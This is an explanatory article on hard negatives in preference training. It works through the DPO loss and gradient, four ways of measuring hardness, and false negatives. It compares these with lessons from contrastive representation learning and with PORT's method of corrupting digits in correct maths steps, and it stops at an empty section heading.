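# Hard negatives in preference training: building rejected responses that are nearly right

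## What is a hard negative in preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it to reproduce good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). After that, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, so that it writes answers like the better one more often. A prompt with its two answers is a preference pair. The better answer is the chosen response and the worse one is the rejected response.

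A hard negative is a rejected response that is difficult to tell from a good one. The word "negative" comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods that train a model by comparing good examples with bad ones. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the chosen response shows the steps leading to 408. A rejected response about the history of multiplication would be an easy negative. A response that shows the same steps but omits the final carry and ends at 308 would be a hard negative. This second response is also a near-miss response, meaning a rejected response that is right in most respects and wrong in one or a few.

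In ordinary preference data, by contrast, the two responses in a pair are usually separate pieces of writing. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) built several datasets on the same 60,000 prompts and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one response in a pair into the other. The average ranged from 370 to 526 when both responses came from the same model, and was 542 when they came from two different models.

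### How a model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step the network turns the prompt and everything written so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and a further table of numbers converts that embedding into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

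$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.36.

Such products shrink quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is −1.02. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −44.6. If this drops by 4, the model is about 55 times less likely to write exactly this response, but the average token probability has only fallen from 0.80 to about 0.78. So a response's log-probability can change by several units during training without the probability of any single token changing much.

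The same sum works for any text, so a developer can calculate how likely the model in training would have been to produce a response written by another model or a person.

### The DPO loss

The older way to train on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model and soon became common. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

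The derivation is short. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of a response, and let beta be the price of drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The model $\pi^*$ that does best at earning reward while paying this price satisfies

$$\log\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)-\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives beta times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards, with $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities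 that a computer can work out directly. Take a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ be the changes in their log-probabilities since the start of training, so that $\Delta^+=\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)$$

averaged over all the pairs. The quantity $m$ is the margin: how much more the chosen response's log-probability has risen since the start of training than the rejected one's, scaled by beta. The loss falls as the margin grows.

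Training follows the gradient of this loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this push. It is near 1 for a pair that the model orders badly relative to the reference model, and it shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting is important. When they raised one probability and lowered the other without it, the model answered requests for summaries by repeating the word "when".

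The margin depends only on changes from the reference model, so a rejected response's low initial probability does not increase it. At the first step, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of one half, whether the rejected response is absurd or subtly wrong.

Suppose beta is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and that partway through training the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 while the rejected one's has fallen by 3. The gap between them has widened by 5, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474, and the weight in the gradient is 0.38. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead fallen by 4 and the rejected one's by 9, all of these values would be the same, because the loss depends only on the difference. But the model would have become about 55 times less likely to write the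 good answer, rather than about seven times more likely.

A rise of 7 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one would also give 0.474. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that DPO can lower its loss in any of these three ways and that the resulting models may be very different. According to Lambert, both responses fall in practice, and the rejected one falls further. Razin and colleagues call the fall of the chosen response "likelihood displacement".

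A larger beta makes the loss flatten out sooner. At beta = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, widening the gap by the same 5 gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079. At beta = 0.1, the gap would have to widen by 25 to reach the same loss. A small beta therefore lets training move the model further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

### Four measures of hardness

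Researchers use "hard" to mean several different things. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, uses "hard negatives" for faulty transcripts that the model still produced after earlier fine-tuning. Other researchers mean that a judge scored the chosen and rejected responses almost equally, or that the two texts share most of their words. The term is useful only when paired with a specific measure of hardness, and four such measures are in use.

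The simplest measure of closeness is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A rejected response is hard by this measure if few edits separate it from the chosen one. Edit distance takes very little compute and does not depend on the model. Huang and Goyal count edits in tokens, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count them in characters.

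Another measure of hardness is the probability that the model in training gives to the rejected response. The more likely the model is to write a wrong answer, the harder that answer is. *AudioLens* (2026), which trains audio-language models to sort speech recordings into groups, finds its hard rejected answers from the mean log-probability per answer token under the initial model. Huang and Goyal use a related measure, the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the reference model.

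A pair can also be hard because its reward gap is small. The reward gap is the difference in quality between the two responses, as a reward model or judge scores them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gap from a dataset's existing ratings. Roughly half of the pairs differ by less than one point in both UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs, and a smaller set of about 7,000.

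By the last measure, a pair is hard when the model computes similar hidden embeddings for the two responses. The CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity) of Razin and colleagues is an example.

These measures do not pick out the same responses. Go back to 17 × 24 and let the chosen response be "340 + 68 = 408". Assume that the model writes numbers digit by digit and that, after "340 + 68 =", it gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.90, the digit 3 a probability of 0.08 and the digit 9 a probability of 0.0001. (The figures are invented, but their order is realistic, because a forgotten carry is a common slip and a 9 has no route into the sum.)

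| Rejected response | Edits from the chosen response | Probability under the model | Reward gap, if the judge checks only the final number | Hidden embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 908 | one digit | almost nil | as large as possible | nearly identical |
| 340 + 68 = 308 | one digit | a real risk | as large as possible | nearly identical |
| 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 148, so 388 | most of the text | a real risk, if the model is shaky on 24 × 7 | as large as possible | further apart |

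Edit distance makes 908 and 308 equally hard and 388 easy. The model's own probabilities make 908 the easy one. None of the three is hard by the reward gap, although a judge that gave credit for the working would narrow the gap for 908 and 308. Embeddings give the same result as edit distance here, because the embedding at each step depends on the tokens before it and the two texts are the same until the last number.

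The difference between 908 and 308 matters if you make negatives by changing digits at random. Both pairs start with a weight of one half in the DPO gradient, so at first a mistake the model makes once in ten thousand tries gets as much weight as one it makes eight times in a hundred.

Defining a near miss for a particular task involves similar choices. *AudioLens* requires a grouping that has the right number of groups but puts some recordings in the wrong one. *Learning What to Learn* (2026), which trains small models on reasoning problems, requires a wrong answer that makes a real attempt at reasoning and reaches a definite final result, on the grounds that a response that trails off gives a teacher model little information about where the reasoning failed.

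### When the rejected response is right

A false negative is a response that the dataset marks as rejected although it is correct or acceptable. If someone pairs "340 + 68 = 408" with "240 + 168 = 408" and marks the second as rejected because a weaker model wrote it, DPO will lower the probability of a correct answer.

Real datasets contain such pairs. *RE-PO* (2025), which proposes a way to give less weight to doubtful labels, describes one from a version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks for a topic label, given only as a number. The chosen response gives the correct label, 13, then continues with a long series of extra problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The rejected response gives 13 with a short note that the item is a film. The note also breaks the numbers-only rule, but this response is much closer to the request. The method assigned the dataset's preference label a confidence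 of about 0.037.

Hard negatives carry more of this risk than easy ones, at least when they are hard because the rejected response is high quality. A nonsense answer is almost never right by accident, but a strong answer that a judge scored half a point lower may well be as good as the preferred one. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to extract sets of items from text, guards against this by comparing every candidate with the known correct set. It never uses a correct prediction as a rejected response, and it drops the training example if it finds no valid wrong one.

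### Where rejected responses come from, and the dispute over them

Developers get rejected responses in several ways. Some corrupt a correct answer by rule, for instance by swapping a number. Some have a person or a strong model make a minimal edit, which changes as few words as possible to make a response better or worse. Others collect on-policy mistakes (sampled from the model being trained) or take answers from a weaker model. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 both paired chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. A single model can also write both responses if it gets contrasting prompts. To train for accuracy, developers insert factual errors into true text. In safety training, the rejected response is often a harmful reply, and the chosen one is a refusal. Developers often combine methods.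 For example, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* starts from a weaker model's errors and falls back on small changes to the correct answer.

Near-miss pairs are meant to make it clearer which difference the model should learn from. Two responses to one prompt usually differ in length, tone, layout and many other ways besides the one that made a judge prefer the first. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that this creates a credit assignment problem, because nothing in the pair shows which difference earned the preference. Near-miss pairs reduce the problem by having fewer differences. For example, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* most often creates errors by replacing items instead of adding or leaving out any, because the model could learn about length if the rejected list were always shorter or longer.

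Huang and Goyal turn this into a score, which divides the reward gap (squashed to between 0 and 0.5 for a correctly ordered pair) by the sum of edit distance, log-probability difference and 1. By this score, the best pair is hard by edit distance and easy by reward gap, like 408 against 308 with an answer-only judge. Across the models they trained, the score's correlation with improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following, was 0.59. None of its components correlated as strongly alone. The correlation is moderate, and the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

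The argument against hard negatives is that near-miss pairs may lower the probability of the good answer along with the bad one. The equal-loss example shows that the DPO loss allows this, and Razin and colleagues find that the chosen response's probability tends to fall more when the two responses are more alike. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three parts by reward gap, trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and got steadily worse win rates as the gap shrank. The small-gap pairs did help when they trained on only the chosen responses with an SFT loss. But a small reward gap is a different kind of hardness from a small edit distance. Two UltraFeedback responses with close scores can be quite dissimilar essays, so the result doesn't settle much about pairs like 408 and 308.

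Some researchers doubt that the choice of rejected response deserves this much attention. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones and saw little change, while better chosen responses helped consistently. They also derive the model that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

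Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If they are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the reference model is already the optimum. This result does not necessarily apply to near misses made by editing the chosen response, because the formula assumes that the two responses are drawn independently. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite problem, that the rejected response dominates the loss so heavily that the chosen one's probability often fails to rise at all. The two findings are compatible, since a rejected response can strongly influence training while its quality makes little difference to the final score.

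## What did contrastive representation learning find about hard negatives?

Researchers in face recognition and web search had to choose negatives years before anyone trained a language model with DPO. They used contrastive learning to train an encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into an embedding. Each training example, called the anchor, is compared with a positive, which should match it, and with negatives, which should not. The positive for a photo is often the same photo cropped or recoloured, and the positive for a search query is a passage that answers it. Training pulls the anchor's embedding towards the positive's and pushes it away from the negatives'. Embeddings usually have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The cosine similarity of two embeddings ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

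### How InfoNCE weights its negatives

The InfoNCE loss comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes it as widely used. Let $s_+$ be the anchor's similarity to its positive and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ its similarities to the negatives. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

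The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss is small when the positive's share is close to 1. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how sharply the shares favour the highest scores.

Let $P_j$ be the share of negative $j$. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{P_j}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_j$$

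Each negative is pushed away from the anchor in proportion to its softmax share, and the pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes. Suppose an anchor has one negative at similarity 0.8 and another at 0.2. At temperature $\tau$, the harder negative gets $e^{0.6/\tau}$ times the push of the easier one, which is about 400 times at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 3.3 times at $\tau = 0.5$.

To test whether this weighting matters, Wang and Liu replaced InfoNCE with a simpler loss that pushes every negative away equally. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings and measured its accuracy, in percent. In another run, they applied the equal push only to the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor.

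| Image dataset | InfoNCE, temperature 0.3 | Equal push, all negatives | Equal push, nearest negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 83.27 | 74.83 | 84.84 |
| CIFAR100 | 56.44 | 39.31 | 55.71 |
| SVHN | 95.47 | 70.83 | 94.99 |
| ImageNet100 | 75.10 | 48.09 | 74.31 |

Pushing all negatives away equally did much worse on all four datasets, but choosing near negatives beforehand made up almost all of the difference. It seems that the emphasis on hard negatives can come from either the loss function or the choice of data.

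Lowering the temperature puts more emphasis on hard negatives, but this does not always improve results. On CIFAR100, accuracy was 51.82% at a temperature of 0.07, 56.44% at 0.3 and 48.33% at 1.0. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts. Wang and Liu trained a model with this limiting loss, and it learned nothing useful. They argue that low temperatures push apart images that belong together, since an image's nearest neighbours often show the same kind of object. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off and proposes adapting the temperature during training.

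### Why the hardest triplets made training collapse

The best-known early warning about hard negatives came from face recognition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained an encoder at Google that turned a photo of a face into 128 numbers. Their loss works on triplets of an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ (another photo of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a photo of someone else):

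$$\mathcal{L}=\big[\,\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\big]_+$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and the bracket counts as zero if its content is negative. The loss vanishes once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least $\alpha$, which was 0.2. (FaceNet calls $\alpha$ a margin, but it is a fixed constant, unlike the margin in DPO.)

Most triplets meet this condition early on, and the encoder learns nothing more from them, so Schroff and colleagues looked for ones that violated it. Searching the whole training set for the hardest negative was infeasible, and they expected mislabelled and badly photographed faces to dominate the result. That worry looks reasonable, since 5 of the 13 same-person pairs that the finished system failed to match on a standard benchmark turned out to be labelling errors in the benchmark.

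FaceNet searched for hard negatives within batches of about 1,800 faces instead of across the whole training set. The hardest negatives could still make the model collapse early in training, with the encoder giving every face the same embedding. To avoid this, FaceNet used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin $\alpha$.

Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Let the squared distance from anchor to positive be 0.5.

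| Squared distance to the negative | Type | Loss | Loss if the encoder collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | easy | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | semi-hard | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | hard | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In a collapsed encoder all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly $\alpha$. Collapse lowers the loss on hard triplets and raises it on semi-hard ones. An encoder trained only on hard triplets can therefore reduce its loss by collapsing, which leaves it unable to tell faces apart.

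*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives two mechanisms by which gradient descent reaches this collapse. First, the direction of the push on a negative depends on the difference between its embedding and the anchor's, so when the two nearly coincide, small random errors in the embeddings determine the direction. Second, because the loss uses squared distances, the push on a negative shrinks to nothing as it nears the anchor, while a distant positive still exerts a strong pull, so all the points drift together.

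Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, add another mechanism, which they call entanglement. The same parameters produce every embedding, so a change that moves one point tends to move nearby points in the same way. If the anchor is very close to a negative, pulling the anchor towards its positive moves the negative in that direction too. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, they drop the pull on the positive and only push the negative away. This let them train on the hardest negatives, and they report better image retrieval than earlier methods on datasets where images of the same class vary a lot.

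Semi-hard negatives have a drawback too. Wu and colleagues point out that training moves quickly at first, then stalls when few negatives remain in the narrow band. FaceNet trained for 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and progress slowed drastically after 500. Random negatives don't solve this, because in 128 or more dimensions nearly all random points are about 1.41 apart, which is usually too far to produce any loss. Wu and colleagues instead drew negatives evenly across the range of distances and capped how often the very close ones could appear. This improved results for almost every loss they tried.

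The hardest negatives do not always cause collapse. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) cites a finding of collapse with batches of thousands, alongside many reports of success. Batch size may explain some of the disagreement, because the hardest negative among 1,800 faces is usually more extreme than the hardest among 80.

### Negatives from the model's own search results

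In dense text retrieval, an encoder embeds the query and all the passages, and the system returns the passages nearest to the query. Training requires passages that do not answer the query. Two easy sources are the other passages in the batch, which are mostly about something else, and BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages by the words they share with the query.

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) introduced a third source of negatives, called ANCE. It searches the collection with the encoder being trained and takes negatives from the highly ranked passages. According to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the argument for ANCE was that batch negatives carry little information and BM25 negatives bias the encoder towards imitating keyword search. An encoder's own top results show where it currently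 goes wrong. In preference-training terms, these negatives are close to on-policy.

ANCE warms up on BM25 negatives, then draws one negative at random from the top 200 passages for each positive instead of always taking the hardest. The random draw plausibly does a similar job to FaceNet's semi-hard rule, since the top-ranked passage may be a correct answer that nobody labelled.

ANCE scored 0.330 on a standard passage-ranking test, against 0.240 for the best traditional system. The score is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the traditional system did not use dense embeddings.

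### Tilting towards similar negatives, and correcting for false ones

FaceNet used labels showing which photos were of the same person. Much of the later work on images uses no labels and draws negatives at random from the data. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020) analyses the false negatives that result. With ten equally common classes, about one in ten random negatives belongs to the anchor's own class, and the loss still pushes it away from the anchor.

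Looking for hard negatives makes the problem of false negatives worse, because both kinds look similar to the anchor and similarity alone cannot separate them. *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) uses the example of a dog as the anchor. A wolf is a hard negative that the encoder should learn to push further away, while another dog is a false negative that should stay close.

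The most influential attempt to handle both problems together is that of Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. They start from the distribution of the data, $p$, and tilt it towards examples that the encoder currently places near the anchor $x$:

$$q_\kappa(x^-)\propto e^{\kappa f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

The concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how hard the negatives are. Robinson and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to DPO's beta. At $\kappa=0$ the negatives are ordinary random draws, and larger values favour more similar ones. The product $f(x)\cdot f(x^-)$ already includes the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5 and $\kappa=1$, a negative at similarity 0.8 is sampled 3.3 times as often as one at 0.2. InfoNCE also pushes it away 3.3 times as hard, so the total push is about 11 times as large.

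The correction for false negatives rests on a simple identity. Let $c$ be the chance that a random example shares the anchor's class. The tilted distribution is then a mixture of true negatives, $q_\kappa^-$, and same-class examples, $q_\kappa^+$, and the first can be recovered by subtraction:

$$q_\kappa=(1-c)\,q_\kappa^-+c\,q_\kappa^+\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_\kappa^-=\frac{q_\kappa-c\,q_\kappa^+}{1-c}$$

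In the loss, this means averaging $e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}$ over the tilted negatives, subtracting the same-class examples' expected contribution, and dividing by $1 - c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the tilted average is 3, and the same-class average is 6, then the corrected value is (3 − 0.6)/0.9, or about 2.67. The correction uses only averages, so it doesn't require knowing which individual negatives are false. Robinson and colleagues estimate the same-class average from the anchor's own positive and treat $c$ as a setting to tune. They also reweight the negatives already in the batch instead of drawing new ones, so the method takes two extra lines of code and no extra compute.

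With 510 negatives per image, the hard-negative method was 7.3 percentage points more accurate than SimCLR on the STL10 dataset and 3 points more accurate on CIFAR100. SimCLR is a standard approach that uses the other images in the batch as negatives. On STL10, the new method needed 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy SimCLR reached in 400. On CIFAR10, a slight gain at small batch sizes disappeared at larger ones. The method also matched or beat the baseline on five of six sentence-classification tasks, mostly by small amounts, but the false-negative correction caused numerical problems on text and had to stay off.

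Jiang, Ishwar and Aeron (2022), in *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning*, reused the code and reported accuracies that separate the two ingredients:

| Dataset | SimCLR | Correction only | Hard negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (10 classes) | 80.2 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 66.6 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
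| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 91.0 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 92.1 |

On STL10, correcting for false negatives matters as much as using hard negatives. On CIFAR100, where only about 1% of random negatives are false, the correction adds almost nothing to the benefit of hard negatives.

Robinson and colleagues found that increasing $\kappa$ did not keep improving accuracy. When they used class labels to supply true positives for the correction, accuracy rose with $\kappa$ and then levelled off, but large values lowered accuracy when they used cropped and recoloured copies, as one must without labels. The drop in that experiment therefore came from false negatives that the approximate correction missed, not from hardness itself.

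False negatives can become more common among the hardest candidates as the encoder improves. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared its class before training, and seven did after. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if an adversary may choose any negatives consistent with the overall distribution of the data, an encoder that maps everything to one point is an optimal response, because the adversary can present the anchor as its own negative. Limiting how far the adversary may depart from random sampling removes this problem, and one natural way of doing so leads to the same exponential formula that Robinson and colleagues had chosen by intuition.

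### What carries over to DPO

With one negative, InfoNCE becomes $-\log\sigma((s_+-s_1)/\tau)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss. DPO uses beta times the log-ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's in place of the similarity divided by the temperature. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds on this shared form to bring retrieval's hard negatives into preference training, and also gives a softmax version of the loss for several rejected responses.

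However, this weighting does not carry over to DPO. InfoNCE scores a negative by its current similarity to the anchor, whereas DPO's margin counts only changes since training began, so every pair starts with the same gradient coefficient, beta/2. Rejected responses also start with equal weight in the softmax version, where each of the $m$ responses has a share of $1/(m+1)$, however plausible it is.

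For 17 × 24, the model assigns a probability of 0.08 to the wrong answer 308 and 0.0001 to the wrong answer 908. A softmax loss over the model's log-probabilities, at a temperature of 1, would push 308 down 800 times as hard as 908.

DPO's weights on different pairs diverge later in training, but only mildly. If the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 20 in one pair and not changed in another, their weights at a beta of 0.1 are 0.12 and 0.50, a ratio of about 4. Unlike in InfoNCE, a pair keeps a high weight if training has not yet widened its gap, even if the model was never likely to write the rejected response.

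In DPO, then, whoever builds the pairs has to supply most of the emphasis on hard negatives. The closest precedent is Wang and Liu's loss that pushes negatives away equally, which worked badly when given all negatives and well when given only near ones. This suggests that choosing rejected responses carefully helps, but the analogy is loose. A random image is usually unrelated to the anchor, whereas even an ordinary rejected response is an attempt at the same prompt. DPO may therefore already have much of the gain that image researchers got by moving away from random negatives.

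DPO also usually has one rejected response per prompt, whereas Robinson and colleagues had 510 negatives. In a large set, a few hard negatives can make up for hundreds of easy ones. When there is only one, its quality and the accuracy of its label matter more. The statistical correction for false negatives helps little here because it relies on averages over many negatives. Someone has to check that the rejected response is actually wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for an essay.

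Another difference is that a language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot make one text less likely without making others more likely. An encoder can move a negative away from the anchor without bringing any particular example closer. If the probability of the digit 3 after "340 + 68 =" falls from 0.08 to 0.01, the other digits gain 0.07 between them. Ideally the 4 gets nearly all of it, but the DPO loss depends only on the chosen and rejected responses, so some could go to a third answer such as 508. Pushing down 908 frees almost nothing, because its probability is already close to zero.

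Exact duplicates cause trouble for encoders but are harmless in DPO, because when the chosen and rejected responses are identical, the two terms of the gradient cancel and the model doesn't change. Near duplicates can cause problems in DPO, and the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe resembles entanglement. But the remedy that Xuan and colleagues used, dropping the pull on the positive, does not transfer easily to language models. It works for an encoder because the negative only has to move away. In a language model, training only against the rejected response would not determine which other texts become more likely, and the correct answer might not be among them.

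## Can correct answers be corrupted by rule?

The cheapest way to make a nearly correct response is to corrupt a correct one. A developer uses a program to alter a verified answer, then checks that the result is wrong. The original becomes the chosen response and the corrupted copy becomes the rejected one. No person or large model has to write the rejected response, the program can make as many corrupted copies as the developer wants, and the two responses share nearly all their words. If the check is sound, the method also avoids false negatives, meaning correct answers labeled as rejected.

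### Replacing the digits in worked solutions

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) used a very simple rule, replacing every digit in a correct solution step with a random digit from 0 to 9 and leaving all other characters unchanged. They split the 7,473 training solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, into steps, which gave 34,197 examples. In each example, the prompt is the question plus the steps so far, the chosen response is the next step, and the rejected response is the corrupted version of that step. In one question, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The correct step "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May".

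The check is minimal. The program redraws the digits until the step differs from the original, and it skips steps without digits. In arithmetic this is nearly always enough, because a step with different numbers is almost certainly wrong. (A redraw could turn 2 × 3 = 6 into 3 × 2 = 6, but only about once in a thousand tries.)

Lahlou and colleagues trained Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, first with SFT on the correct steps and then with DPO on the pairs at a beta of 0.2. They tested it on GSM8K, on the harder algebra problems of AQuA, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy in the table is in percent.

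| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| SFT only | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| DPO, one corrupted copy of each step | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| DPO, three corrupted copies of each step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| DPO, steps from Gemma-2B-it, digits corrupted | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| DPO, steps from Llama-7B, digits corrupted | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
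| DPO, one corrupted copy plus one Llama-7B step | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the base model solves 721, the SFT model 731 and the DPO model 777. Using three corrupted copies instead of one solves five more problems on GSM8K and five fewer on AQuA. On ARC-Challenge, the DPO model answers one fewer question correctly than the base model, which Lahlou and colleagues attribute to the science questions needing different skills. The score on a test of joining the last letters of words rose from 16.67% to 18.67%.

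When they built the pairs from AQuA's training problems instead, AQuA accuracy rose to 37.40%, whereas SFT on the same problems left it at 31.50%. The gain over SFT is 5.9 percentage points, and the paper's figure of 18.73% is the relative increase. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, every version of the method beat the base score of 38.51% on GSM8K.

The team chose beta, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data based on accuracy on the GSM8K test set itself, which inflates the GSM8K results. The AQuA results don't have this problem, but the test set has only 254 questions, so the rise from 31.50% to 35.04% is a difference of nine questions. The method was also sensitive to prompt format. When the team put three worked examples before each training prompt, GSM8K accuracy after DPO fell to 50.11%, below the base model's.

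### The weak-model comparison and the other losses

Another way to build rejected steps is to ask a smaller model for the next step and treat whatever it writes as wrong, but small models often get grade-school maths right. A small Llama 2 chat model, asked for the first step of the Natalia problem, correctly worked out 24 clips for May, so labelling its step as wrong would have created a false negative. Lahlou and colleagues tried a version of DPO designed for unreliable labels, but it didn't help, so they corrupted the digits in the small models' steps too.

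The weak-model rows in the table therefore also use digit corruption, but on a different sentence from the chosen one. Corrupting the chosen step did better on GSM8K, by 2.8 points over Llama-7B's steps and 5.2 over Gemma-2B-it's. It also beat corrupted steps from the team's own DPO-trained Falcon2-11B, which gave 55.65%. Using three weak-model steps per prompt lowered GSM8K scores to 54.51% for Llama-7B and 51.40% for Gemma-2B-it. These results fit D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument for pairs with few differences, but they aren't a clean test of it. The team discarded Gemma-2B-it replies that ignored the required format, so the datasets may differ in size, and on ARC-Challenge the Llama-7B steps did slightly better.

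Lahlou and colleagues also trained on the digit-corrupted pairs with three methods related to DPO, tuning each separately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, reached 56.40% on GSM8K. ORPO, which merges SFT and preference training into one stage, reached 55.42%. KTO, which labels each response good or bad on its own, reached 54.59%, no better than the base model. KTO is the only one of the four methods that ignores the pairing, so corrupted steps may be useful because they are compared side by side with correct ones, but one model and one dataset are weak evidence for this.

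### Rules that imitate particular mistakes

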